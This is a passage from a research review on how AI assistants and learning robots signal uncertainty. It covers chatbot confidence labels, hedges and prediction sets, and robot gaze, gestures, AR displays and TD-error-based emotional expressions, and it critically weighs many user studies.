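| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words significantly raised agreement with the model overall, from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about equal for right and wrong answers. This may be because a model can write a false sentence with few low-confidence words, and readers may take the lack of red as reassurance.

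People who saw the diagram checked answers less often. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. That would help if the percentages were reliable, but they came from a model that is often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately kept answers whose uncertainty was misleading.

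The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Each display used a different calculation and a different kind of picture, so the shading may have failed because of the numbers behind it or because it was hard to read. The researchers argue that this reflects how such displays work in practice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another test of highlighted words, with 400 people working on logic problems and on estimating quantities from images. It also tested a permanent disclaimer and advice that only implied the answer. All three measures reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the system. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing badly. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether highlighting makes people more or less trusting,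 but neither showed that it reliably helps them pick out the errors.

### Percentages and labels

Before chat assistants, researchers mostly studied classifiers, programs that sort things into categories and can show a confidence percentage beside each result. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and others in which these percentages made people better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions. They also cite a house valuation study by Prabhudesai and others in which a chart of the system's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically.

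Newer results with language models are less encouraging. The single percentage from GPT-4o mini did not improve accuracy, and in a much larger experiment, confidence displays hardly changed people's opinions. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people in the United States a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons (alone or with confident or doubtful wording), or nothing.

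People who saw some sign of confidence gave answers marked as high confidence an average of 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers marked as low confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Even answers marked as low confidence scored above the middle of the scale.

Plain labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages. Half of the answers were wrong, so less trust was often appropriate, and the higher trust doesn't make labels better. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between displays. It rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points when the chatbot had shown high confidence and 0.41 when it had shown low confidence.

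Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious displays may be safer, because people judge a system most harshly when it is confident and wrong. But their study measured opinions, and participants had nothing to accept or reject. Understating a system's confidence to protect its reputation is also bad calibration, and users may ignore good advice as a result.

Their interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the displays had so little effect. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed exact, but the users disagreed about what a percentage meant, and several changed their minds during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A user like her relies on the confidence display instead of checking, even when the display is perfectly calibrated. In a survey of 1,000 users by the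 same team, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, and much less common than searching online.

These are reactions to one screenshot, and regular users may behave differently. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled experiments show the effect of a particular cue, while users in real conversations meet many cues at once. Records of real conversations show what people typed next, but not what they believed or did. Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) write in *CURE2026* that researchers still have no agreed guidelines for communicating uncertainty.

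### Prediction sets

A system can also show uncertainty by offering several answers. Conformal prediction, the method used to decide when a robot should ask for help, can produce such a list for a person, with a guarantee that it includes the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. An image classifier might offer only "wolf" for a clear photograph but "wolf, husky, malamute" for a blurred one, with the longer list indicating more uncertainty.

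*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a pre-registered experiment in which people chose one label for each item. Conformal sets, which vary in length, helped them more than fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage had to come from the varying length. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites a separate study by Babbar and others, which also found that sets can make people more accurate.

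Sets work best when the person has information the model lacks. Someone who has owned a husky can choose from the three breeds, but most people couldn't choose among three drug doses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. A classifier that gives "wolf" 90% and "husky" 8% could print the same list as one that gives them 50% and 48%.

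A set can also do harm when it omits the right answer, which happens in one case in ten with a 90% guarantee. Someone who would have named the breed correctly unaided may choose a wrong one from the list. Straitouri and others have studied this risk, which they call counterfactual harm. Average accuracy can rise even when some people do worse than they would have alone.

### When a hedge costs more than it saves

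The main objection to hedging is that it also makes people less likely to accept right answers. In the medical experiment, an impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, the harm from a small drop in acceptance of right answers can outweigh the benefit of a larger drop for wrong ones.

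Whether it does depends on which answers carry the hedge. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the impersonal hedge pays off when

15.2 × (chance the answer is wrong) > 11.7 × (chance it is right)

which means hedging only answers with at least a 43% chance of being wrong. For the first-person hedge, which cost 3.0 points on right answers and saved 8.4 on wrong ones, the threshold is 26%. Take an invented assistant that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and puts an impersonal hedge on 20 of the 100.

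| Hedges placed | On right answers | On wrong answers | Extra right answers rejected | Extra wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Mostly on errors | 8 | 12 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Hedges do more good than harm here if the system hedges more often when it is wrong, but random hedges do net harm. The benefit is small, about one better decision in 100, though these figures are based on how people reacted to random hedges. The thresholds are also approximate because they come from an unplanned analysis of eight questions.

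Current models could probably place hedges this well. The second row of the table corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' confidence usually scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It is harder for a developer to ensure that answers without a hedge are nearly always correct. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. If it hedged those answers instead, most of its correct answers would come with a warning, and users might soon stop noticing it.

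There is little direct evidence that people respond better when a system hedges more on answers that are more likely to be wrong. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues supports the idea, but they never showed anyone a system whose stated confidence consistently matched its accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Radensky and others varied how well a music recommender's confidence matched its accuracy. Accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though people could still reject good recommendations. The uncertainty displays from GPT-4o mini came from a real model but were often overconfident, and they didn't help.

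The right threshold also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If accepting a wrong drug dose is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the impersonal hedge is worth using once the chance of error reaches 13%, instead of 43%. An assistant that uses the same threshold for snake plants and blood-pressure drugs will hedge too often about the plants or too rarely about the drugs.

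## Robot gestures, gaze, motion and touch as signals of uncertainty

Someone guiding a robot arm by hand is watching the arm and has no hand free, so they can easily miss a percentage on a screen. Researchers have therefore tried conveying this information through the robot's movements, or through lights, projections and wearable devices close to the work. People notice these signals quickly, but each signal conveys only a small part of what the learning system has calculated, and the person often has to guess which part.

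### What each channel carries

Learners usually use gaze to show which action they have chosen. In Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), learners that people trained with rewards used gaze to show what they were about to do. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this let people give more informative rewards, which sped up the learning. But gaze alone doesn't show whether the chosen action had a probability of 51% or 99%.

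Once a robot has calculated which question to ask, it can point to an object or a place to show what the question is about.

A robot can use nods, head shakes and shrugs to show its predicted answer and roughly how confident it is. The humanoid robot Simon nodded or shook its head to give the answer that most of its hypotheses predicted, and added a shrug if any of them predicted otherwise. If the hypotheses were evenly split, it only shrugged. These five possible replies did not distinguish a narrow majority from a large one.

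Hesitation could convey more information, because speed varies continuously and can represent any probability. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, 167 people online judged a robot practising a task they were asked to imagine having taught it. Its gaze patterns, arm speed and pauses systematically changed how they perceived it, including how confident and eager to learn it seemed. The robot in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020) sometimes struck an "uncertain" pose before pointing at the ball it had chosen, one of a set of emotional expressions driven by its learning. Movement can also show a specific problem. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that repeatedly starts to lift an object to show that it is too heavy.

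Coloured lights work well for showing a few states, such as "working" and "needs help". One design wraps LEDs around a robot arm so that one person can monitor several robots at once.

Robots can show locations through projections or augmented reality (AR), which overlays graphics on the user's view of the room. A projector can draw an arrow on the floor to show where a robot is heading, and an AR headset can mark the points a robot arm has learned to reach. In an experiment by Diehl and others, cited in the review, people spotted faulty motions equally well in AR and on an ordinary screen but preferred AR.

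Vibration usually signals only yes or no. Mullen and others gave teachers a wristband that vibrated whenever the robot was unsure about its next action. Touch can also indicate a location if the device is on the robot. Alvarez Valdivia and others wrapped inflatable sleeves around several joints of a robot arm. When the robot was unsure how to move a joint, they inflated the sleeve there, where the teacher's hand would feel it.

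### Simon's silent questions

In the 2010 pilot by Chao and colleagues, nine people taught the robot Simon four symbols, each made from two paper shapes. A "snowman", for instance, was a small circle above a large one. The teacher arranged two shapes in front of Simon and said "this is a snowman", "this is not a snowman" or "is this a snowman?"

For seven of the nine teachers, Simon followed each example with a question. It couldn't yet speak or pick up the pieces, so it asked by pointing at the top or bottom shape, then looking at one of six groups of shapes on the table, then lighting its ears in a colour. Pointing at the bottom shape, looking at the small circles and lighting its ears red meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" The researchers told these teachers that the robot might try to communicate, but not how. The other two teachers saw no questions, and the robot didn't shrug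 when they tested it.

Five of the seven people misread the robot Simon's questions. Some thought that Simon was pointing at a shape because the shape was relevant, or that its ears turned red because it was angry. They gathered from the questions only that Simon needed more examples, though they did understand its shrug.

| Teachers | People | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
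| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.75% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no signals | 2 | 79.52% | 25 minutes |
| Saw the signals but misread the questions | 5 | 70.76% | 32 minutes |

A sample of nine people is too small to establish an effect, and Chao and colleagues say that none of these differences is significant. Two of the three groups were also defined only afterwards, by who had understood the robot's ears, and people who can do that may be better teachers anyway. The order of the bottom two rows is uncertain too, because the paper's text gives 70.76% as the average for both groups together in one place and calls their accuracy similar in another.

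One of the two people who understood the questions worked them out only when he reached his third symbol. He taught that one and the fourth perfectly, and the other person taught all four perfectly. If the average of 93.75% weights all eight symbols equally, his first two averaged 75%, about the same as the people who didn't understand the questions. He had more practice by then, but the jump suggests that understanding the questions helped.

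The pilot also shows how an ambiguous signal might be worse than none. The two teachers who saw no signals had to keep track of the combinations themselves, so they worked through them systematically. About 16% of their examples taught Simon nothing new, compared with 30% for the five teachers who misread the questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that these five didn't keep track because they had the impression that Simon was doing so. The gestures may have created this impression without indicating what to show next, and when Simon shrugged, the teachers gave it more examples, apparently at random.

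Both people who understood the questions wanted more control over the teaching. One followed every suggestion and was glad the robot, Simon, could work out what it needed. But he was "skeptical" when the questions stopped, so he tested Simon many times and added examples of his own just in case, which taught Simon nothing new. The other thought it inefficient to change only one shape at a time. He felt an urge to "disobey", and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity".

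The two teachers who saw no signals, by contrast, wished that Simon could ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

### A teacher who tracks the robot's belief

Huang and colleagues tried to inform teachers about a robot's learning while letting them choose every example. When the teacher picks up an object to show the robot which bin it belongs in, the robot looks at the bin where it expects her to put it. She then puts the object in the correct bin, and the robot learns from that. The glance takes no extra time and lets the teacher check what the robot knows.

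The robot holds a belief, a probability for each sorting rule it considers possible. To predict the teacher's next action, it adds up what the rules imply:

P(bin) = Σ P(bin | rule) × P(rule)

The robot looks at the bin with the highest total probability and turns its head at a speed proportional to that total. Suppose it gives 70% to the rule "put things in the nearest bin" and 30% to "match the shape", and that people always follow their rule. For an object near bin 1 but shaped like bin 2, the robot will look at bin 1 and turn its head at 70% of its top speed.

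Real teachers have to make assumptions about the robot they are teaching. Huang and colleagues model a teacher who knows how the robot updates its belief but not what it believed at the start or which features it can perceive. She therefore considers several possibilities for both and uses each of the robot's glances to judge which are right. If she knew exactly what the robot believed at the start and how it learns, she could calculate its current belief after every example and would learn nothing new from its glances.

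As an invented example, say she gives a 90% chance that the robot started out neutral and 10% that it started with a strong preference for the nearest bin. She has already shown it several objects that go by shape. She now picks up another that is near bin 1 but belongs in bin 2, and expects a neutral robot to look at bin 1 with a probability of 20% and a biased one with 90%. It looks at bin 1. The chance that it is biased is now

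(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%

The figure rises to 69% after a second such glance and to 91% after a third. Without the glances, it would have stayed at 10%, and she would have assumed that her examples were working and stopped too early. Because of them, she knows to show more objects that go by shape. The model assumes that she always picks the example she expects to improve the robot's performance most.

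In simulations, feedback improved what the robot learned only when the teacher was wrong about the robot's starting belief. When the robot lacked a feature it needed, or learned a separate rule for each bin, no examples could have taught it the task. Feedback still helped the simulated teachers in these cases. Most could use it to track the robot's performance and see when to give up, whereas without it they greatly overestimated the robot. The most sophisticated teachers did this almost perfectly, but the simulations always included the correct model of the robot among the possibilities these teachers considered.

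### What real teachers got from the feedback

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on 87 people online. Each taught a virtual learner to sort objects that lay in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. In this version, the learner moved to its chosen bin and announced its guess, so no one had to interpret a gesture.

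To measure comprehension, the researchers took the teacher's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the learner knew a rule and subtracted the learner's actual performance on that rule. A rating of 0.9 for a rule the learner got right 60% of the time gives a gap of 0.3.

| What the learner started with | Effect of feedback on the gap | Effect on what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between rules | Smaller for both rules | None |
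| Strong preference for the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| No ability to perceive shape | Smaller for the shape rule | Worse |

Learning improved where the model had predicted it would. The last row shows a drawback. People who saw that the learner kept failing on the outer ring gave it more examples from there until they realised that it couldn't learn the rule. They came to understand the learner more accurately, but it performed worse, and the extra examples may have damaged its grasp of the rule it could learn.

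Everyone first taught without feedback, so practice could explain some of the gains. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since learners with no preference should also have benefited from their teachers' practice. The test for learning also has 1,925 degrees of freedom, far too many for 87 people, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

The third experiment used gaze alone. Seventeen students taught a PR2, a large two-armed robot, that started with the preference for the nearest bin. Nobody told them what its gaze meant. Nine worked out that the gaze was related to what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or that it was acknowledging the lesson, because a glance down at the bin in front of it resembled a nod.

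In the group of nine, the robot learned more with gaze than without (p = 0.01), and people showed it more of the objects it was getting wrong. The group of eight had just as much practice but showed no such improvement, so practice is a poor explanation for the first group's gains. Huang and colleagues treat the results only as trends because the groups were so small.

More worryingly, the eight people who misread the gaze still found it easier to tell what the robot knew (p = 0.049) and when to stop teaching (p = 0.036). Judged by a questionnaire alone, the gaze would have seemed to work for them too.

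The attempt to show confidence through speed failed, as hardly anyone noticed that the robot's head turned at different speeds. In the online experiment, people whose learner always moved at the same speed taught it about as well as those whose learner varied its speed. They also found it easier to know when to stop and were happier to teach it again, though they tended to overestimate how well it had learned the shape rule. The 167 people who rated a robot's confidence from its pauses and arm speed had nothing to do but watch it perform, whereas a teacher choosing the next object has less attention to spare for how fast a head turns.

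### A screen and gestures on Pepper

Hirschmanner, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transparency Methods in a Robot Word-Learning System*, compared gestures with a written display. The humanoid robot Pepper watched people take, put and push objects while they described what they were doing, and learned which words went with which objects and actions. It scored each pair by how much more often the two occurred together than chance would predict:

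Score = ln [P(both) ÷ (P(word) × P(object))] ÷ −ln P(both)

Suppose that in 20 demonstrations a teacher says "box" in five, moves the box in five, and does both in four. The pairing of the word with the box scores 0.72. If the teacher says "the" in all 20, its pairing with the box scores 0.

*Robot Learning from Humans in Everyday Life Scenarios* (Hirschmanner and Vincze, 2022) summarises a study of 32 people that compared three versions of Pepper, a robot, as it learned words. The basic version only learned. The second version's screen showed the vocabulary so far and what the speech recogniser had heard. The third version looked and pointed at objects, either to ask for more information or to announce a word it had learned. Performance did not differ significantly between the versions, but with so few people, the study could have missed a modest gain from the screen or the gestures.

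People who knew more about the system's state also felt more in control and thought their teaching had gone better. This is a correlation, and successful teaching may have produced both the knowledge and these impressions. The gestures made people interact more with Pepper, which could keep a teacher engaged but also added noise to the data the robot learned from.

### Markers in the room and a squeeze on the wrist

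Habibian and colleagues end their review with an experiment on the chair-building arm. Twelve people corrected the arm by hand as it tried to pick up the legs and insert them. The arm used a committee of control networks and counted as unsure when the positions they chose differed by more than a set amount.

Everyone taught the arm in three ways. In one, the arm's movements were their only feedback. In another, a monitor showed the points the arm planned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if it was unsure. In the third, an AR headset showed the points in the room, and an inflatable band squeezed the teacher's wrist as the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

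With movement alone, people misjudged which leg the arm was going for in 35% of trials, so they corrected a step it wasn't attempting. With either the monitor or the headset and wristband, they were right every time. The arm also placed the legs with less error afterwards when people had used the monitor rather than movement alone (p < 0.05), and with the least error when they had used the headset and wristband (p < 0.001 against each of the others).

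This is strong evidence that people benefit from seeing where an arm plans to go, but weaker evidence about signals of uncertainty. Both displays showed planned positions and confidence together, and a teacher needs only the positions to tell which leg the arm is reaching for. The experiment also cannot separate the headset's effect from the wristband's. The earlier study by Mullen and others is more useful on this point. It used AR to show what the robot had learned and vibration to signal doubt, and the combination led to better team performance than either alone.

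People gave the monitor the highest preference scores, although it was not the most accurate method. Several said the headset was heavy and uncomfortable, and others disliked looking away from the robot to read the monitor. Eight of the twelve participants had interacted with a robot before, so first-time users might have more trouble with either device.

In *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) tested whether people retain what a display teaches them. They divided 36 novices into three groups, who each guided a robot arm. One group saw AR warnings, in which parts of the arm changed colour as a joint neared the end of its range or two sections came close to colliding. Another group only watched the robot replay what it had learned, and a third had both. Everyone then taught a pouring task without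 feedback.

| Feedback during the first task | Successful demonstrations, first task | Successful demonstrations, pouring | Time per pouring demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 78% | 49% | 20.2 s |
| AR warnings | 86% | 83% | 11.8 s |
| Both | 94% | 82% | 11.5 s |

The benefit clearly outlasted the display, but it is less clear what people had learned. Bilal and colleagues attribute the benefit to a better understanding of the robot's limits, but in the pouring task the groups that had seen the warnings kept no further from the joint limits than the replay group. Those who had seen only the warnings brought sections of the arm closer together, leaving 10.7 cm between them instead of 12.4 cm. They may have learned how much room they had, or just become more fluent at moving the arm.

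A joint limit is also much easier to display accurately than uncertainty. The range of each joint is known exactly, but a red marker for "unsure" is only as reliable as the estimate it is based on.

*Train your robot in AR*, a 2025 study, used a holographic robot that displayed the actions and objects it had recognised, then asked spoken-style questions about how far a lesson extended. For example, after someone heated milk in a microwave, it asked whether a microwave could also heat cola. People generally found the system understandable and trustworthy, and those who thought they understood it better also trusted it more. Few returned for further sessions, and there were no significant changes between sessions, so the study offers little evidence that people come to understand such a robot better with time.

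### Which messages need words

Gestures and displays can show a location clearly. A marker on the hole that the chair arm plans to use needs little interpretation, and gaze also works if the possible targets are far apart. Gestures and displays can also give a simple warning that the robot is unsure. Even the teachers who misread Simon's questions understood its shrug, and a person who is looking elsewhere can still notice a squeeze on the wrist.

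The degree of confidence is harder to convey. Head speed could represent any probability, but hardly anyone noticed it. A colour scale or a few levels of vibration might work better, but a user deciding whether a 70% chance justifies two minutes of checking needs the number, or at least a phrase with a known meaning.

A robot needs words to ask a question unless it can act the question out. With two shapes in use and 22 left on the table, the robot Simon had 44 possible replacements to propose. A teacher had to combine three gestures to identify the one Simon meant, when a single spoken sentence would have been enough. Chao and colleagues postponed their full experiment until Simon could speak or move the pieces itself.

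Robots also need words to explain why they are uncertain. A shrug doesn't show whether the arm can't see the hole or has never encountered this kind of chair, and the teacher should respond differently to each. In *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, 64 people tried to work out why a simulated robot had failed in 12 situations. They were more accurate when they could ask it questions, with or without visual aids, than when they had no help.

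Verbal explanations also have drawbacks. A robot that announced its expected bin for every object would soon tire its users. Habibian and colleagues cite an experiment in which short, focused explanations helped people find errors in a robot's policy more than long ones did, and another in which well-designed sounds and movements conveyed a robot's internal state better than speech.

Explaining the gesture once in words may be enough. Saying "I look at the bin where I expect you to put the object" takes a few seconds, and might have helped the eight students who took the PR2's gaze for politeness. Huang and colleagues suggest testing such an explanation. Results from the online learner, which announced its guesses, also suggest that words help, but none of these experiments compared the same gaze with and without an explanation.

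## Showing how reward changes what a robot has learned

The PR2's glance at a bin showed what the robot expected at that moment. A robot that learns from reward revises its expectations after every action, and a teacher who could see those revisions might know whether the training was working. Some researchers have tried to convey the revisions through facial expressions and spoken phrases. Others show the user what the robot has learned to value.

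### Exploring or lost

A robot that learns by trial and error sometimes has to take an action it doesn't rate highest, or it would never discover that another one was better. Researchers call this exploration, and taking the top-rated action exploitation. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, point out that an observer cannot tell exploration from exploitation of a bad policy. Both can produce the same clumsy move, but the teacher should leave an exploring robot alone and correct one that has learned the wrong thing.

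In one hypothetical example, someone has just unpacked a household robot and finds it wandering around the bedroom. The owner assumes it is lost and guides it back to the living room, but it returns to the bedroom and keeps wandering. The dealer explains that the robot is exploring, which is normal. The next time it wanders around the bedroom, though, the owner still won't know whether it is exploring or lost.

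Broekens and Chetouani propose that the robot should display emotions calculated from the same signal that drives its learning.

### The temporal-difference error

Many robots learn by estimating the value of each state, V, which is the total future reward they expect from there. After each action, the robot has new information: the reward r it just received and the value of the state it has reached. The temporal-difference error (TD error) is the gap between this new estimate and the old one:

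TD error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

As before, γ discounts later rewards. The robot then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

New V(now) = V(now) + α × TD error

The learning rate, α, sets how far each update moves a state's estimated value. Suppose a robot is rearranging cubes and receives a reward of −0.001 for each move, with a discount factor, γ, of 0.9 and an α of 0.5. It values its current state at 0.40, and its next move could lead to a state it values at 0.60 or one it values at 0.30.

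| | Move to the better state | Move to the worse state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, r | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| γV(next) | 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 |
| V(now) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| TD error | +0.139 | −0.131 |
| New V(now) | 0.4695 | 0.3345 |

In Broekens and Chetouani's scheme, a positive error appears as joy and a negative one as distress. Hope and fear stand for positive and negative errors that the robot predicts. To calculate them, it needs a model of what its actions lead to, so that it can simulate a few steps ahead. In one of their simulations, an agent walking along a cliff on a slippery slope showed more fear closer to the edge. *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret* (Broekens and Dai, 2019) adds regret, for cases where a disappointing result makes an action the agent rejected look better.

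The bedroom story goes differently when the robot shows these emotions. It looks happy as it wanders around, so the owner guesses it is learning something. When the owner tries to lead it away, it shows distress and then fear. Later, when the owner asks for a drink, the robot looks hopeful and leaves the bedroom, and the owner concludes that it was never lost.

The happy ending depends on how the designers set up the reward, however. This robot gets reward for reducing its uncertainty about the house, so exploring produces positive errors. If it got reward only for fetching drinks, wandering away from the kitchen would take it to states of lower value. The errors would be negative, as in the right-hand column of the table, and the robot would look distressed while exploring quite normally. (Broekens and Chetouani's own formula gives a value to each action instead of each state. With that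 version, trying an action the robot already rates as poor may produce no error at all.)

A robot that has settled on a bad policy is even harder to detect. Once it has learned to predict its own poor results, its temporal-difference (TD) errors shrink towards zero and it shows no distress. The TD error measures whether results were better or worse than the robot predicted, not whether the robot is doing the right thing.

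A simpler way to distinguish exploration from a bad policy is for the robot to alternate between practising alone and showing a person its learned policy, as in a method by Warnell and others that Habibian and colleagues describe. If the person knows which phase the robot is in, a clumsy move during the showing phase means that the policy needs correcting. But a robot that learns in someone's bedroom can't always practise out of sight.

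### From an error to a phrase

To display TD errors, a designer has to decide which expression goes with each range of error. Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues (2023) did this in *Unveiling the Learning Curve* for Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. They wrote phrases for it to speak after each move, which they call inner speech, and chose matching facial expressions. Most ranges have two phrases that the robot can switch between, and the table gives one of them.

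| TD error | Inner speech | Facial expression |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | "WOW, exploring is good for me" | Elation |
| 0.1 to 1 | "I am doing great" | Strong surprise or happiness |
| 0.00001 to 0.1 | "I am learning" | Medium surprise or happiness |
| 0.000000001 to 0.00001 | "I am getting better" | Mild surprise or happiness |
| 0 to 0.000000001 | "I am learning in baby steps" | Confidence |
| −0.0009 to 0 | "I could have made a better choice" | Mild disgust or sadness |
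| −0.001 to −0.0009 | "This is not good" | Medium disgust or sadness |
| −1 to −0.001 | "It was not a good move at all" | Strong disgust or sadness |
| Below −1 | "From all these mistakes, I should have learned something" | Anger |

The error of +0.139 in the earlier example becomes "I am doing great", and −0.131 becomes "It was not a good move at all".

The ranges of error that the phrases cover are very uneven. Errors of 0.00001 and 0.1 get the same phrase, although one is 10,000 times the other. The phrases are also much stronger for small negative errors than for small positive ones. An error of +0.002 gets "I am learning", while −0.002 gets "It was not a good move at all", the same as an error of −1. If all the robot's values start at zero, its first move has an error of −0.001, which is just the penalty for moving, so the robot will say "This is not good" even if the move was right.

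Positive errors also fade as the robot masters a task. Suppose the last move earns a reward of 1, the robot initially values the position before that move at 0, and α is 0.5. Its errors on successive attempts are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. It will say "I am doing great" the first four times and "I am learning" from the fifth to the seventeenth. From the thirty-first attempt it will say "I am learning in baby steps", which a listener could easily take to mean that it is struggling, when it has practically nothing left to learn about that move.

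Broekens and Chetouani think this fading supports their theory, because people's joy also fades when they hear the same joke again. The fading may make the emotion more realistic, but it also makes the display a worse guide to what the robot can do.

An earlier design, described in *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours* by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, avoids the problem by reversing the scale. The robot uses hope and fear to express how certain it is about its current action. It shows hope if its latest update changed the action's value by no more than 10%, and fear if the change was larger. As the errors approach zero, its pointing becomes faster and more decisive. The robot therefore looks confident both when it has mastered the task and when it has settled on the wrong answer.

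### What teachers understood

*Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* reports on 23 people who taught iCub, a small humanoid robot, to point at balls in a certain order. The robot used their continuous joystick feedback as reward. In one session, the robot only pointed. In the other, it looked at its chosen ball before pointing, moved its hand around in midair first if it was uncertain, and changed its facial expression according to the temporal-difference (TD) error.

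When the robot only pointed, people began giving feedback, on average, halfway through the movement. With the expressive robot, they were already giving feedback while it looked at the ball. The earlier feedback shows that they understood which ball it would choose, but not that they knew what it had learned about the whole sequence.

People also pushed the joystick towards negative while the robot hesitated, even when it then chose the right ball. The feedback was slight in those cases, but a robot that treated it as reward would be punished for a correct choice because it had shown doubt.

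The same team tested their model on iCub again in a fuller account, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021). Teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive. Movement revealed its internal state better than facial expressions did, and gaze worked well for showing what it was about to do. But when the robot expressed doubt through its movements, people sometimes misread the action itself. The researchers also identified a period during each action when feedback was reliable enough to use as reward, which could help with the joystick problem.

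One problem with the faces, according to Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, was that people took them for reactions to their own feedback. They therefore had their robot show joy or sadness in response to the teacher's rating, and hope or fear to express certainty. To test this, 28 people each chose a secret sequence of two coloured balls and rated the robot's guesses from −3 to 3. The robot showed only joy and sadness to half of them, and all four emotions to the rest.

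About three-quarters of the people who saw all four emotions thought the robot had learned from their ratings, compared with half of the other group. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), which is unsurprising with 14 people in each group. The question is also a weak test of comprehension, because the robot was learning from the ratings in both groups and anyone who assumed so would have been right.

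*Unveiling the Learning Curve* used a better measure, which was whether people could tell when a robot had finished learning. Over a video link, 108 people watched Furhat learn to move two cubes between three pillars into an arrangement they had chosen. A third of them heard the robot's inner speech, a third saw emotions on its face, and a third got a mixture, with faces for small errors and speech for large ones. They pressed a stop button when they believed the robot had learned the best way to do the task. A person who understands the robot should press the button soon after it finishes learning.

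The inner-speech and facial-emotion groups differed in how many rounds of learning they thought the robot needed (p = 0.046). Judging by the test statistic, those who heard speech stopped sooner. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that inner speech made the learning more transparent, but stopping sooner is better only if the robot has finished learning. The groups did not differ significantly in the gap between when people pressed the button and when the robot's values settled. Because that gap measures how well people judged when the robot had finished, the claim that inner speech improved understanding is weak.

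The p-value of 0.046 is not strong evidence either. Three groups make three pairs to compare, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also had no group without a display, so it can't show whether any of the three displays was better than none.

*The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 61 people taught NAO, a small humanoid robot, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on request. For one group, the robot was neutral. For a second, it expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases. For example, it said "Hooray" when the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better or worse an outcome is than the robot predicted, was above 0.2. A third group also heard which colour the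 hope or fear was about, as in "I am hoping for red".

The emotions made almost no difference. The robot learned equally fast in all three groups, and people chose colours in much the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in the ratings was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the neutral one.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens attribute their result to the task, which was simple enough for the teacher to follow without help. The teacher also had no useful way to respond to the robot's emotions. If the robot showed fear of the colour blue, the teacher still had to teach it blue. The robot never acted without a command, so the teacher did not have to decide whether to step in. The researchers recommend harder tasks in which the robot has some autonomy and its emotions show the teacher how to help.

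This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. The study also provides little evidence about comprehension. Its questionnaire included a scale for how clear the robot was, but the researchers dropped it because people's answers to its items were too inconsistent.

### Signs of feeling

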